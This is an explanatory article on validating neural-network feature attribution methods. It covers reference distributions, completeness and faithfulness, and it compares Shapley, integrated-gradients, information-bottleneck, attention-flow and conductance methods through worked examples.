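# Validating feature attribution methods for neural networks against reference distributions

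## What a feature attribution claims and what it could be checked against

A feature attribution method scores each part of a trained model's input by how much it contributed to one prediction. Researchers built such methods because a neural network computes its output from a great many learned weights, and reading them reveals little about why the network turned down a loan, for example. Lenders can use the scores to tell an applicant what counted against them, doctors to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, and engineers to find faults in the network. However, different methods often score the same prediction differently, and for an ordinary trained network nobody has the correct scores to check them against.

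### One prediction, one list of scores

A trained network is a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a number, such as the estimated risk that a borrower will default. If the network classifies photographs, $f$ is its score for one class. A feature is a unit of the input that an attribution method scores, such as a table column, a pixel, or a word piece (a fragment of text that a language model handles as one unit). An attribution is the list of scores $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, one per feature, that the method assigns to one prediction of one model. A positive score means that the feature pushed the output up, and a negative score means that it pushed the output down. For an image, people usually draw the scores as a heatmap over it.

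In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) trained a model on five columns of loan data from the lender Lending Club and picked a high-income applicant whom it would reject, with a default score of 0.28. They used decision trees rather than a neural network, but the arithmetic of the attribution scores is the same for both. The number of recently opened accounts received an attribution of 0.10, the address 0.03, and credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio 0.00 each.

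Those five numbers are local, meaning they concern only this applicant. How much a feature matters across a whole data set is a separate quantity. A column that records bankruptcies might determine the outcome of a handful of applications and barely affect the rest, so it would have large local scores for a few people and little overall importance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a method called SAGE that measures overall importance. SAGE divides up the model's predictive performance on the data, whereas a local method divides up one output.

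### Important compared with what?

The applicant's five scores add up to 0.13, but the model's output was 0.28. Most of the difference is the model's average output over all applicants, 0.14, and the rest is rounding. Merrick and Taly had explained why this applicant's output was above that average. When they instead compared the applicant with accepted applicants, whose average output was 0.05, the list of scores changed.

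| Compared with | Average output | Credit score | Address | Income | Recent accounts | Debt-to-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The two rows use the same model and applicant but different reference distributions. Recent accounts make up roughly 70% of the difference to be explained when the reference is all applicants, but a little under half when it is accepted applicants. Three features that seemed irrelevant in the first row also contribute in the second. The second row is probably more useful to someone who wants to know what kept them from getting a loan.

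Everyday explanations have the same structure. People say why one thing happened rather than another, according to social science work cited in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). American credit law leaves the choice of comparison open. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, which interprets the rule on what lenders must tell rejected applicants, accepts at least two ways of picking the reasons from a credit scoring system. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below those at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below all applicants. The two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal.

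A few methods, such as the plain gradient, need no reference input. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount, so it describes the network's sensitivity near $x$ but does not divide the output among the features. A method that divides the output needs a reference input to start from. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue that when people blame a cause, they implicitly imagine its absence, and that an attribution method has to represent this absence somehow.

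Sundararajan and colleagues represent the absence of a feature with a baseline, a single input that the method compares with the input being explained. For photographs, they suggest an all-black image. A reference distribution is the distribution from which a method draws baselines, or stand-in values for features it treats as absent. For a model that assesses applicants, this distribution could cover all applicants or only accepted ones. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) replaces the hand-picked baseline of Sundararajan and colleagues with draws from the data.

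Many methods aim at a property called completeness. The scores must sum to the prediction minus the average prediction under the reference distribution $D$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}[f(r)]$$

The formula follows from the case of one baseline. If the scores against each baseline $r$ sum to $f(x) - f(r)$, then the scores averaged over many baselines sum to the average of $f(x) - f(r)$. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) states this property for the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, and Merrick and Taly derive the matching result for scores based on Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players.

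Completeness determines the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. A method that gave the whole 0.14 to the applicant's address would satisfy it. Sarpong and Commey work through an example that can be checked by hand, the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), the method of Sundararajan and colleagues gives each feature ½. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Both sets of attributions sum to 1, as completeness requires, and each is correct for its baseline.

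Averaging over many baselines can also hide large positive and negative scores that cancel each other. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had an average score of only 3 in a prediction of 210 rentals, even though it had the largest score of any feature in more than 60 percent of the individual comparisons.

### Three places where a distribution enters

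Researchers use distributions for three purposes when they compute and test attributions. These purposes are easy to mix up because the same rows of data can serve all three.

One reference distribution is part of the attribution method itself. To find out what the network would output without an applicant's income, the method has to fill in some number for income, because the network cannot run with a missing value. The method may draw that number without regard to the applicant's other features, or only from people who resemble the applicant in those features. This choice is part of the definition of the attribution score.

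Testing a finished attribution introduces a second rule for handling missing features, in addition to the one used to compute the scores. Suppose an experimenter deletes the ten highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the output falls, reasoning that a good attribution should have found the pixels that matter. The experimenter has to replace those pixels with something, such as black, noise, a blur, or pixels from another photograph. This choice is the test's removal rule, and the experimenter can make it without looking at how the method computed its scores. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), which studies models that predict how students will answer questions, uses both kinds of rule. Its attribution method needs a rule for omitted features to compute the scores. The test then removes the top-ranked features altogether and retrains the model without them.

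The removal rule can produce an off-distribution input, one unlike the network's training data, on which the network's behaviour may be uninformative. Sundararajan and colleagues object that pixel deletion may lower the score simply because the network was never trained on such images. The stand-in values used inside an attribution method carry the same risk. If two columns are always equal in the data, the input (1, 0) never occurs, yet many methods will evaluate the network on it. A test can also favour a method whose baseline matches the test's removal rule. For example, a method with a black baseline may do well on a test that blackens pixels only because the two measure nearly the same thing.

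The last use is a statistical test of whether a score, such as 0.10 for recent accounts, is higher than chance would produce. An experimenter can shuffle the default records among the borrowers so that no column predicts default any longer, retrain the network from scratch and recompute the scores. Repeating this many times gives a null distribution, which is the distribution of scores when the relation under test has been destroyed. If 0.10 is a typical value in this distribution, it is not evidence that the network learned anything about recent accounts.

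A reference distribution cannot provide this check, because it only supplies inputs for comparison and leaves the trained network unchanged. An error bar cannot provide it either. Merrick and Taly's 95 percent confidence intervals for the loan scores are narrower than ±0.001, but they measure how much the average would change with another sample of reference applicants. A network trained on shuffled records could have equally narrow intervals.

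### Two kinds of ground truth

An attribution can be checked against two kinds of ground truth. Data ground truth is the set of features related to the target in the process that generated the data. Model ground truth is the set of features that the network uses, whether or not they are related to the target. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) draw this distinction in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* and say that most evaluation frameworks concern model ground truth. The credit rule also concerns the model. According to the CFPB, a lender must disclose a factor that its scoring system actually used, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness.

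In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) show that a network can ignore a feature that predicts the class. They joined pairs of small pictures, one above the other. One class paired a handwritten 0 with a car and the other paired a handwritten 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the class. They trained networks on 50,000 of these images and then swapped halves between test images at random. The networks' ability to separate the classes fell to chance when the digits were swapped but stayed perfect when the vehicles were swapped, which shows that they had learned the digit and ignored the vehicle.

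For these images, the data ground truth includes both halves, but the model ground truth includes only the digit. A heatmap that highlighted the truck would match the data but misdescribe the network. The images are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the effect is widespread, but this case shows that knowing the data is not enough to determine what a network uses.

The amount of training data can also change the answer. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that a network behaves as if it were minimising the length of its rule's description plus the number of training examples times the rule's average excess error. With few examples, the second term is small, so a crude rule gives the lowest total. With more examples, a complicated rule that predicts better can give a lower total despite its longer description.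 They tested this on handwritten digits with a misleading colour and a small watermark added, and report that the networks switched features in the predicted order as the training set grew. Two networks trained on small and large samples from the same source may therefore have different model ground truths.

Neither kind of reference is available for an ordinary network. Nobody has written down the process that generates credit histories, for example. Anyone who has the network can run it on any input, but even 20 features have more than a million subsets to test. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also note that removing a feature from real data usually means replacing it with an estimate, which may create artefacts. Sundararajan and colleagues reported in 2017 that no empirical test they could think of could show whether a bad result came from the altered data, a misbehaving network or a misbehaving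 attribution method.

Even when the network is fully known, the size of each feature's contribution is partly a matter of convention. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the true importance of a part of the input as the drop in output when that part is removed. For $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), if removing a feature means setting it to zero, removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each feature therefore has importance 1, for a total of 2, but completeness requires the total to be 1. The function clearly uses both features, but how much each one contributes depends on the comparison chosen.

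### Why a sensible heatmap is weak evidence

Faithfulness is agreement between an attribution and how the network actually depends on its features. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any short summary of a complicated calculation loses something.

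People cannot judge whether a heatmap is faithful by looking at it. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the network well enough to judge the heatmap would not need it. Human labels of the "right" pixels do not test faithfulness either, because they record what the network ought to use. Nor is an attribution shown to be faithful when it helps users make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the network is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the network's output, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the network reached that output.

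Image heatmaps are especially prone to this because a viewer who sees the outline of an object can assume that it shows the network's reasoning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared some heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using any network, and found a striking resemblance. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation, a popular method, still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, although the network had only memorised its training set.

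A useful check has to be able to come out against the attribution, a condition that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets for explanations of models in general. Researchers have looked for such checks in seven places:

- They prove theorems about which properties, completeness among them, a method has for every network.
- They run several methods on the same prediction and measure how far the scores agree.
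- They plant relevant features in artificial data and see whether a method finds them after training.
- They build networks by hand, or train them under tight control, so that they know the mechanism in advance.
- They remove high-scoring features from the input and record what happens to the output.
- They randomise the weights, the labels or the inputs and check whether the scores change as they should.
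- They intervene on hidden units inside a language model and compare the effects with what the attribution predicted.

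## How Shapley, path-integral and information-flow methods compute their scores

Shapley methods switch features on one at a time and record how the output changes. Path-integral methods move the whole input gradually from a baseline to its actual value and add up the output's slopes along the way. Researchers use "information flow" for several unrelated quantities, some of which are not in the units of the output.

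### Shapley values

To apply the game theory rule behind Shapley values to a prediction, one treats the features as players and defines a payoff for every group of them. A coalition $S$ is a set of features that count as present. The value function $v(S)$ is the network's output when only those features are present. With a single baseline $r$, it is

$$v(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S}),$$

where the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and all others take their values from $r$. With a reference distribution, $v(S)$ is the average of this output over many draws of the absent features. A marginal reference draws them without regard to the features that are present, and a conditional reference draws them given those features. According to Sarpong and Commey, the choice of value function is often the most consequential one in a Shapley method.

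The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a coalition $S$ is $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, the change in output when $i$ joins. It usually depends on who is already there. An applicant's income might matter a great deal when the credit score is missing and hardly at all when it is present. The Shapley value therefore averages over every coalition that $i$ could join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

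Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. If the features are added in a random order, the weight of $S$ is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ are added before $i$. With three features, $i$ is equally likely to be added first, second or third, so the empty coalition has weight 1/3, the two one-feature coalitions have weight 1/6 each, and the two-feature coalition has weight 1/3. The Shapley value is thus the average change in output when feature $i$ is added, taken over all orderings.

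Completeness follows because, in any one order, the value goes from $v(\varnothing)$, where every feature is absent, to $v(N)$, where every feature is present, so the changes sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. Averaging over orders leaves this sum unchanged.

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute because each added feature doubles the number of coalitions. A feature is either in or out, so $d$ features form $2^d$ coalitions, which is 1,024 for ten features and more than a billion for 30. A reference distribution multiplies the number of network runs, because each $v(S)$ is then an average over baselines. With 100 baselines, the million or so coalitions of 20 features need about 105 million runs. Sarpong and Commey put the limit for exact computation at around 20 features.

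### Estimating Shapley values from samples

The most direct approximation is to sample orders at random. For each order, a program starts with all features absent, switches them on one at a time, and records the change at each step, which gives a marginal contribution for every feature. The average over $M$ orders has no systematic error, and its variance falls in proportion to $1/M$, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. Sampling can still require a lot of computation. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

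KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), turns the problem into a regression. It approximates $v(S)$ by a constant plus one coefficient for each feature present, and chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{S} w(S)\Bigl(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad w(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

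Other weights $w$ would give other coefficients, as *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains. With these weights and every coalition in the sum, the coefficients equal the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the fit must match $v(\varnothing)$ and $v(N)$ exactly.

The program evaluates only a sample of coalitions. The software package *shapr* (2025) draws them with probabilities proportional to $w(S)$ and always includes the empty and full coalitions. With 20 features, it draws one-feature coalitions about five times as often as ten-feature coalitions, although there are only 20 of the former and 184,756 of the latter. The regression uses each evaluation to estimate all the scores. According to *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, it therefore needs fewer evaluations than the direct formula for similar accuracy.

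Estimates from random feature orders and from KernelSHAP both satisfy completeness, however small the sample. The changes along any single order add up to the full difference, and KernelSHAP constrains its fit to give the correct total. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the sample was large enough. To check that, one can repeat the computation with fresh samples and see how much the scores change.

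### From the gradient to integrated gradients

One backward pass, the same operation that training uses, computes the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ for all features without evaluating coalitions. Some methods multiply the gradient by the feature's value, by analogy with a linear model, where coefficient times value is the obvious contribution.

However, the gradient can miss a feature's contribution where the output is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-feature example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU, a common building block of networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so the feature gets a score of 0, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

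Their remedy, integrated gradients, takes the gradient at every point on the straight line from the baseline $r$ to the input $x$:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(r + \alpha(x-r)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

$\alpha$ is how far along the line the point is. In the one-feature example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in output.

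With many features, each small step along the line changes the output a little, and that change splits into one part per feature, equal to the slope in that feature times the distance that feature moved. The parts from all the steps add up to $f(x) - f(r)$, which is completeness for a single baseline.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\phi_i \approx (x_i - r_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f\bigl(r + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-r)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

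Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5 percent, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the output difference and using more steps if they do not. This check can detect numerical error here, unlike with sampled Shapley values.

The formula is older than neural network attribution. Economists who study cost sharing ask how to split a joint project's bill when the cost depends on every participant's demand. In 1974, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a rule that corresponds to scaling all demands up from zero in proportion and charging each participant its demand times the average marginal cost along that path. This is integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) had already linked cost sharing to attribution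 and noted that attribution drops cost-sharing theory's assumption that a larger demand never lowers the cost. The assumption doesn't suit neural networks because raising a feature often lowers the output, which is where negative scores come from.

### One function, two complete answers

Shapley values and integrated gradients both satisfy completeness but can divide the same total differently. For example, the output of $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 x_2$ rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1), so each method's scores must sum to 1.

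The Shapley calculation needs four outputs. With no feature present the output is $f(0,0)=0$, with only the first it is $f(1,0)=0$, with only the second it is $f(0,1)=0$, and with both it is $f(1,1)=1$. Whichever feature arrives first changes nothing, and whichever arrives last adds 1. Each is last in half the orders, so

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac12$$

KernelSHAP gets the same scores by weighted regression. The two one-feature coalitions have value 0 and equal weight, so the regression minimizes $\phi_1^2 + \phi_2^2$ subject to $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 1$, which gives $\phi_1 = \phi_2 = 1/2$.

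For integrated gradients, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The slope in $x_1$ is $2x_1x_2$, or $2\alpha^2$ on the line, and the slope in $x_2$ is $x_1^2$, or $\alpha^2$. Therefore

$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac23, \qquad \phi_2 = \int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac13$$

With only ten steps, the numerical sum gives 0.77 and 0.385. These add up to 1.155, so the check on the total would fail. With 100 steps, the total is 1.015.

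The two methods give different scores because they evaluate the function in different places. The Shapley value uses only the four corners of the square. Since $0^2 = 0$ and $1^2 = 1$, the functions $x_1^2x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ are equal at all four corners and receive the same Shapley values. For the same reason, $x_1^9x_2$ would also get 1/2 and 1/2. Integrated gradients uses only the slopes along the diagonal, which depend on the exponent, so it would give $x_1^9x_2$ the scores 9/10 and 1/10. Changing the function around the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) would not affect these scores as long as the slopes on the diagonal stayed the same.

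The squared term is essential here because, as *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* proves, the two rules agree on every multilinear function, meaning one in which no feature multiplies itself. But networks are rarely multilinear. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the rules on $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients gives it the entire change of 1. Shapley gives each feature 1/2, because the minimum stays at 0 until both have risen. The researchers call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

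### Other paths, and paths through distributions

The straight line is one path among many. For any smooth path $\gamma(\alpha)$ from the baseline to the input, the score

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

still satisfies completeness. The path determines the division. If $x_2$ follows the curve $x_2 = x_1^2$ rather than the diagonal, the scores of $x_1^2x_2$ change from (2/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2). The Shapley value fits into this picture too. Switching on $x_1$ first and $x_2$ second follows two edges of the square and gives (0, 1), the opposite order gives (1, 0), and the Shapley value is their average.

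Several methods for images replace the straight line. Blur-IG starts from a blurred image and restores the detail step by step. Guided IG adapts its path to the network to avoid regions with steep gradients, which tend to produce noisy scores. Integrated Decision Gradients gives extra weight to the part of the path where the output changes fastest. Expected gradients keeps the straight line but averages over many baselines from the data.

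Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, argue that a path through single inputs has a basic weakness, because an input's score can depend on what the function does far from that input. They built a two-dimensional function with one bump and moved the bump in a circle around the baseline while tracking the attribution at a fixed point. When the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to the fixed point, the integrated gradients at that point changed considerably, although the bump was never close to it.

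Their method, Reveal-IG, moves through a series of probability distributions. It starts with a broad distribution, which represents knowing little about the input, and ends with a narrow one around $x$. At each stage it uses the network's average output over that distribution,

$$G(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_\theta}[f(z)],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters that set the distribution's position and width. The score of a feature is the change in $G$ that comes from changes in that feature's own parameters:

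$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \mu_i'(t)\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial \mu_i}\,dt \;+\; \int_0^1 \ell_i'(t)\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial \ell_i}\,dt$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the mean of feature $i$, $\ell_i$ is the logarithm of its variance, and $t$ runs from 0 at the broad distribution to 1 at the narrow one. Primes denote derivatives with respect to $t$. For images, each colour value of each pixel has its own normal distribution, which starts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 after standardisation. It ends with the actual colour value as its mean and, in the main experiments, a standard deviation of 0.25. For tables, the method keeps the values that occur in the training data and gradually shifts weight towards those similar to the values being explained, such as an applicant's. Only the weights change, so this version also works for models without gradients.

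If both features of $x_1^2x_2$ follow the bell curves just described, with the final ones centred on 1, the average output rises from 0 to $1 + 0.25^2 = 1.0625$. It ends above 1 because the spread in $x_1$ raises the average of its square. The scores sum to 1.0625, so completeness holds for the average output but not for the network's actual output at (1, 1), which is 1. If the means and variances change at a steady rate, the scores are about 0.20 for $x_1$ and 0.86 for $x_2$. They are far from (2/3, 1/3) mostly because the starting distribution is broad. The Shapley values with that same distribution as reference are 0 and 1.

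Reveal-IG reduces the effect of the distant bump but does not remove it. It also treats pixels or columns as independent, so it can run the network on unrealistic combinations of values. It is also slower. Murphy and Shrestha report about 1.1 seconds per image on a standard image network, compared with 0.165 seconds for integrated gradients. On a table of bicycle rentals, it took 1.5 seconds per prediction, while the older methods took 1 to 3 milliseconds.

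### Information that survives noise

Information bottleneck attribution measures something else, namely how much of a hidden layer's content the network can lose and still make its prediction. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, insert noise into one hidden layer of a trained image network and leave its weights alone. If $R$ is the activation of a hidden unit (the number that it passes on), the next layer receives

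$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon$$

The signal passes unchanged at $\lambda = 1$ and is replaced entirely by the noise $\varepsilon$ at $\lambda = 0$. The noise is drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean $\mu_R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$ as the unit's usual activations. This is the method's reference distribution, and it describes activations inside the network, whereas those of Shapley and path methods describe inputs.

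The method then searches for the $\lambda$ of every unit that blocks as much as possible without spoiling the prediction. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_I$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, is small when the network still gives the target class a high probability. The second term is the information that passes through the layer. For each unit, this is how far the distribution of $Z$ for this image departs from the bell curve of pure noise, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. $\beta$ sets the weight on blocking information relative to keeping the prediction.

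Schulz and colleagues run this search separately for each image. They start with $\lambda \approx 0.993$ everywhere, so almost everything passes, and take ten optimisation steps, each with ten copies of the image under different noise. A smoothing filter keeps neighbouring values of $\lambda$ similar. Finally, they add up the information from all units at each position and stretch the resulting map to the size of the image.

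The score of one unit is easy to work out. Let $a = (R - \mu_R)/\sigma_R$ be the number of standard deviations by which the activation exceeds its mean. The divergence is then

$$\ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda} + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2a^2}{2} - \frac12,$$

a special case of a formula in Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. For an activation one standard deviation above its mean and $\lambda = 1/2$, this is $0.693 + 0.25 - 0.5 = 0.443$. Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts it to about 0.64 bits.

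An activation one standard deviation below the mean also scores 0.64 bits, because $a$ enters only as a square. The score therefore has no sign and doesn't show whether a region is evidence for or against the class. The bits in a layer also don't add up to the prediction or to any difference between outputs. An activation exactly at its mean still scores 0.46 bits at $\lambda = 1/2$, because letting half the signal through narrows down the activation's value even when it is typical.

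Because the formula overestimates the information, a score of zero means that no information from that region gets through. The prediction survives without it, so the region was not necessary. But Schulz and colleagues add that the network might still use the region when there is no noise. For example, if a photograph shows two dogs and either is enough to identify the class, the search may block one of them even though the network uses both when no noise is added.

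The map also depends on $\beta$. When $\beta$ is too high, all information disappears and the map is uniform. Schulz and colleagues chose the setting that did best on a test that degrades parts of the image, so the method's results on similar tests may be too favorable.

The choice of layer also matters, because a map from a deep layer becomes blurry when stretched over the image, while in early layers the bell curve is a poor approximation and exaggerates the information. Zhang and colleagues show this with a photograph of a broom, which fades from the map as the bottleneck moves towards the input. Their method first finds a bottleneck in a deep layer. It then searches for a noisy version of the input that produces the same distribution of activations in that layer, and uses this as the starting point for a final bottleneck on the input itself. The scores then apply to individual pixels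 or words without stretching.

### Attention as a network of pipes

Attention flow applies to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each layer of a transformer updates its representation of every word piece by mixing in information from the others in proportions called attention weights. In 2020, Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed treating these weights as the capacities of pipes between nodes, with one node for each word piece in each layer. A standard algorithm finds the largest total flow the pipes can carry between the output nodes and the input nodes, and each word piece's score is the flow through its input node.

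A route can carry no more than its smallest weight, so a route with weights of 0.8 and 0.3 can carry at most 0.3. The amounts carried by separate routes to the same token are added together. The calculation therefore includes indirect influence across layers, which the weights of a single layer do not show.

However, the largest total can be unique while the scores are not. Suppose that a node receives at most 0.5 and can pass up to 0.5 to each of two word pieces. Sending everything to one, everything to the other, or 0.25 to each all achieve the same total. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, found that such ties are frequent in practice. Their generalisation maximises

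$$F(g) + \mu\sum_{e}\bigl[\log g_e + \log(u_e - g_e)\bigr],$$

where $F(g)$ is the total flow, $g_e$ is the flow through pipe $e$, $u_e$ is its capacity and $\mu$ is a small positive number. The logarithms become hugely negative when a pipe is nearly empty or nearly full, so the formula favours flows in between and has exactly one solution. In the example, each word piece gets about 0.25.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht offer two other choices of capacity. One uses the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight and sets negative values to zero. The other multiplies that gradient by the weight. Both make the flow specific to a particular output, which the attention weights alone do not do.

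They prove that the unique flows are Shapley values, but for a different game from KernelSHAP's. In their game, $v(S)$ is the total flow through the word pieces in $S$, so each word piece always contributes its own flow, and that flow is its Shapley value. The scores are never negative, and they sum to the total flow rather than to a difference in the network's output. They leave out every computation in the transformer other than attention. Sundararajan and colleagues had made a similar objection to using attention as attribution in an older kind of language network, where an input could also reach the output through the network's memory.

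### Integrated gradients through a hidden unit

Conductance splits up integrated gradients according to the hidden units that they pass through. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the conductance of a hidden unit $y$ as

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y = \sum_i (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

with both slopes taken on the straight line from $r$ to $x$. The product of slopes is the chain rule of calculus, restricted to the route through $y$. Without the sum over $i$, the formula gives the part of feature $i$'s score that goes through $y$.

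Suppose a network computes $x_1^2x_2$ in two stages, with hidden units $h_1 = x_1x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1$ and output $h_1h_2$. At the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the integrated gradients attributions split up as follows.

| | Through $h_1$ | Through $h_2$ | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| $x_2$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Conductance | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Each row sums to a feature's score, and each column sums to a hidden unit's conductance. In any layer that every route from input to output must cross, the conductances sum to $f(x) - f(r)$.

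*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* describes conductance as a path method for the second half of the network. As the input moves along its straight line, the values of the hidden units follow a path, which in this example is the curve $(\alpha^2, \alpha)$, and the conductances are the path scores along that curve. They depend on how the network computes its output. Another network could compute $x_1^2x_2$ using hidden units with different conductances, but its input features would receive the same integrated gradients.

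Conductance can be positive or negative, whereas a ReLU unit's activation is never negative. The unit can still lower the network's output if later weights are negative, and its conductance is then usually negative.

### Credit along causal links

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) traces influence through a causal graph, a diagram of which features cause which others in the world, rather than through the inside of the network. In the paper's example, a model predicts whether a pavement is slippery from the season, rain, a sprinkler and whether the pavement is wet. If the model's formula uses only the sprinkler and the wetness, Shapley values with a marginal reference give the season a score of 0, even though a change of season would change the prediction by affecting rain and sprinkler use.

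Shapley Flow scores the arrows of the graph, including those from features into the model. It starts with every feature at its baseline value, then sends the new values along the routes through the graph, following each route to the model's output before starting the next. It credits any resulting change in the output to every arrow on that route, then averages these credits over the possible orders of the routes. There can be a great many orders, so Wang and colleagues sampled 10,000 in their experiments.

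If $x_1$ causes $x_2$ in the earlier example, $x_1^2x_2$, then $x_1$ affects the model by two routes, directly and through $x_2$. The output stays at 0 after whichever route comes first and rises to 1 after the other. Each route comes second in half the orderings, so the arrows from $x_1$ to the model, from $x_1$ to $x_2$ and from $x_2$ to the model all score 1/2.

The three scores sum to 1.5, but completeness applies to the arrows that cross any cut separating the causes from the output. The scores on the two arrows into the model sum to 1, and so do those on the two arrows out of $x_1$. The scores on the arrows into the model match the ordinary Shapley values, while those on the arrows out of $x_1$ include the credit $x_1$ receives through $x_2$. If no feature causes another, Shapley Flow gives the same scores as an ordinary Shapley method.

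The method needs the causal graph as an input, and a wrong graph produces wrong credit even when the calculation is correct. Wang and colleagues drew the graph for a health survey with 18 measurements from their own limited knowledge, and they describe it as an oversimplification.

### The methods side by side

In the table, the output gap is the difference between the prediction and the output, or average output, under the method's reference.

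| Method | What it measures | Unit | Reference | Do the scores sum to the output gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output at the input | Output per unit of the feature | None | No |
| Shapley values, KernelSHAP | Average change when a feature joins those present | Output | Baseline or reference distribution | Yes, even with few samples |
| Integrated gradients | Slopes added up along a straight line | Output | One baseline | Yes, apart from numerical error |
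| Reveal-IG | Change in average output as a distribution narrows | Output | Broad starting distribution | Only if the average output at the end stands in for the prediction |
| Information bottleneck attribution | Information left after noise in one layer | Bits | Bell curve fitted to hidden activations | No |
| Attention flow | Flow through a network of attention capacities | Attention weight, or its gradient-based replacement | None | No, they sum to the total flow |
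| Conductance | Integrated gradients passing through a hidden unit | Output | One baseline | Yes, across a complete layer |
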